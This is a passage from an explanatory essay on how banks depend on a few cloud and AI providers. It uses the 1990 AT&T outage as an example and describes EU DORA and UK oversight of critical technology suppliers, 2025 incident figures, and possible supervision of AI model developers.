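A right to switch providers within weeks does not help during a 24-hour outage. Email already works between competing providers, yet people with Microsoft mailboxes could not use them in November. Kehoe writes that complaints about Google's Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because messages to Microsoft's customers bounced back. Even if switching is free, customers who want to keep working during an outage still have to pay for a second service.

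An older case shows how competition and interoperability can help within minutes of a failure. The American telephone monopoly AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984, and the settlement required those companies to connect callers to competing long-distance networks as well as to AT&T's. On 15 January 1990 a software defect spread among AT&T's long-distance switches, and for nine hours about half the calls on its network failed. Customers of its competitors MCI and Sprint could still make calls, and many AT&T customers could reach those networks by first dialling a five-digit code. The break-up had left AT&T's long-distance network as one failure domain, but callers had alternatives. Changing networks was easier for them than changing cloud providers is, because they had no data to move first.

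### Supervising the suppliers of banks

European financial law relies mainly on supervision. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. The European Union's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022) requires them to consider, before they buy a critical service, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already depend on it. They must weigh the alternatives but may still choose the same supplier. The legislators declined to set strict caps "at this stage" because these might hinder business and restrict the freedom to make contracts.

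Advising each bank to diversify its suppliers can increase the risk to the banking system as a whole. Suppose 50 banks run both their payments and their mobile apps on provider A, and another 50 run both on provider B. If A fails, payments and apps stop at half the banks, and people with accounts at two banks may still be able to pay. If every bank then diversifies by putting payments on A and apps on B, each depends less on one supplier, but a failure at A stops payments at all 100 banks.

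DORA addresses the sector as a whole by supervising critical suppliers. In November 2025 European regulators designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they used banks' records of their contracts to judge how important each supplier was and how easily customers could replace it. The regulators can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier for refusing to cooperate with an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using a supplier. That would be hardest with the listed suppliers, since regulators chose them partly because they are hard to replace.

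Most of the largest suppliers are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

The UK has a similar regime. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the local companies of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle that came under oversight on 13 July 2026. Regulators can make and enforce rules for them, but only for the services that matter to the whole financial sector. Banks remain responsible for their choice of supplier, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*. Three months after oversight began, the power failure at Google's London site disrupted several British banks. The regime was too new to be judged by that failure,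 but better supervision might eventually find faults like the one in Google's generator controls.

It is also too early to measure DORA's effect. Financial companies reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025 and attributed 29 per cent to failures at other companies. Most incidents did little harm, and only 30 affected more than a million transactions. The European Supervisory Authorities caution that these counts do not measure risk. Many small banks in the same group share one system, so a single failure can produce dozens of reports. Supervision of the 19 suppliers had barely begun, so these figures are a baseline for later years.

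There is little sign so far that dependence has fallen. In early 2025, ECB Banking Supervision reported that banks still relied on a limited number of suppliers and were outsourcing more. In November 2026, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still warned of heavy reliance on a small cluster of suppliers. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reported that clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, face pressure to diversify, but this is only a first step.

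At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, European regulators said specialist AI companies would probably meet DORA's criteria for supervision too, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet on the list of supervised providers, and the regulators gave no timetable. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate particular AI companies, as Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports.

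An ECB paper gives a reason to look at AI models separately from clouds. Banks that use the same AI technology can share a risk even if one uses it to detect fraud and another to manage investments, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A bank may also depend on an AI developer it has no contract with, because software it buys from another company uses the developer's model. Two banks that buy from different software companies could still both lose service if those companies use the same model and it fails. Regulators can find such cases only if the software companies disclose which models they use.
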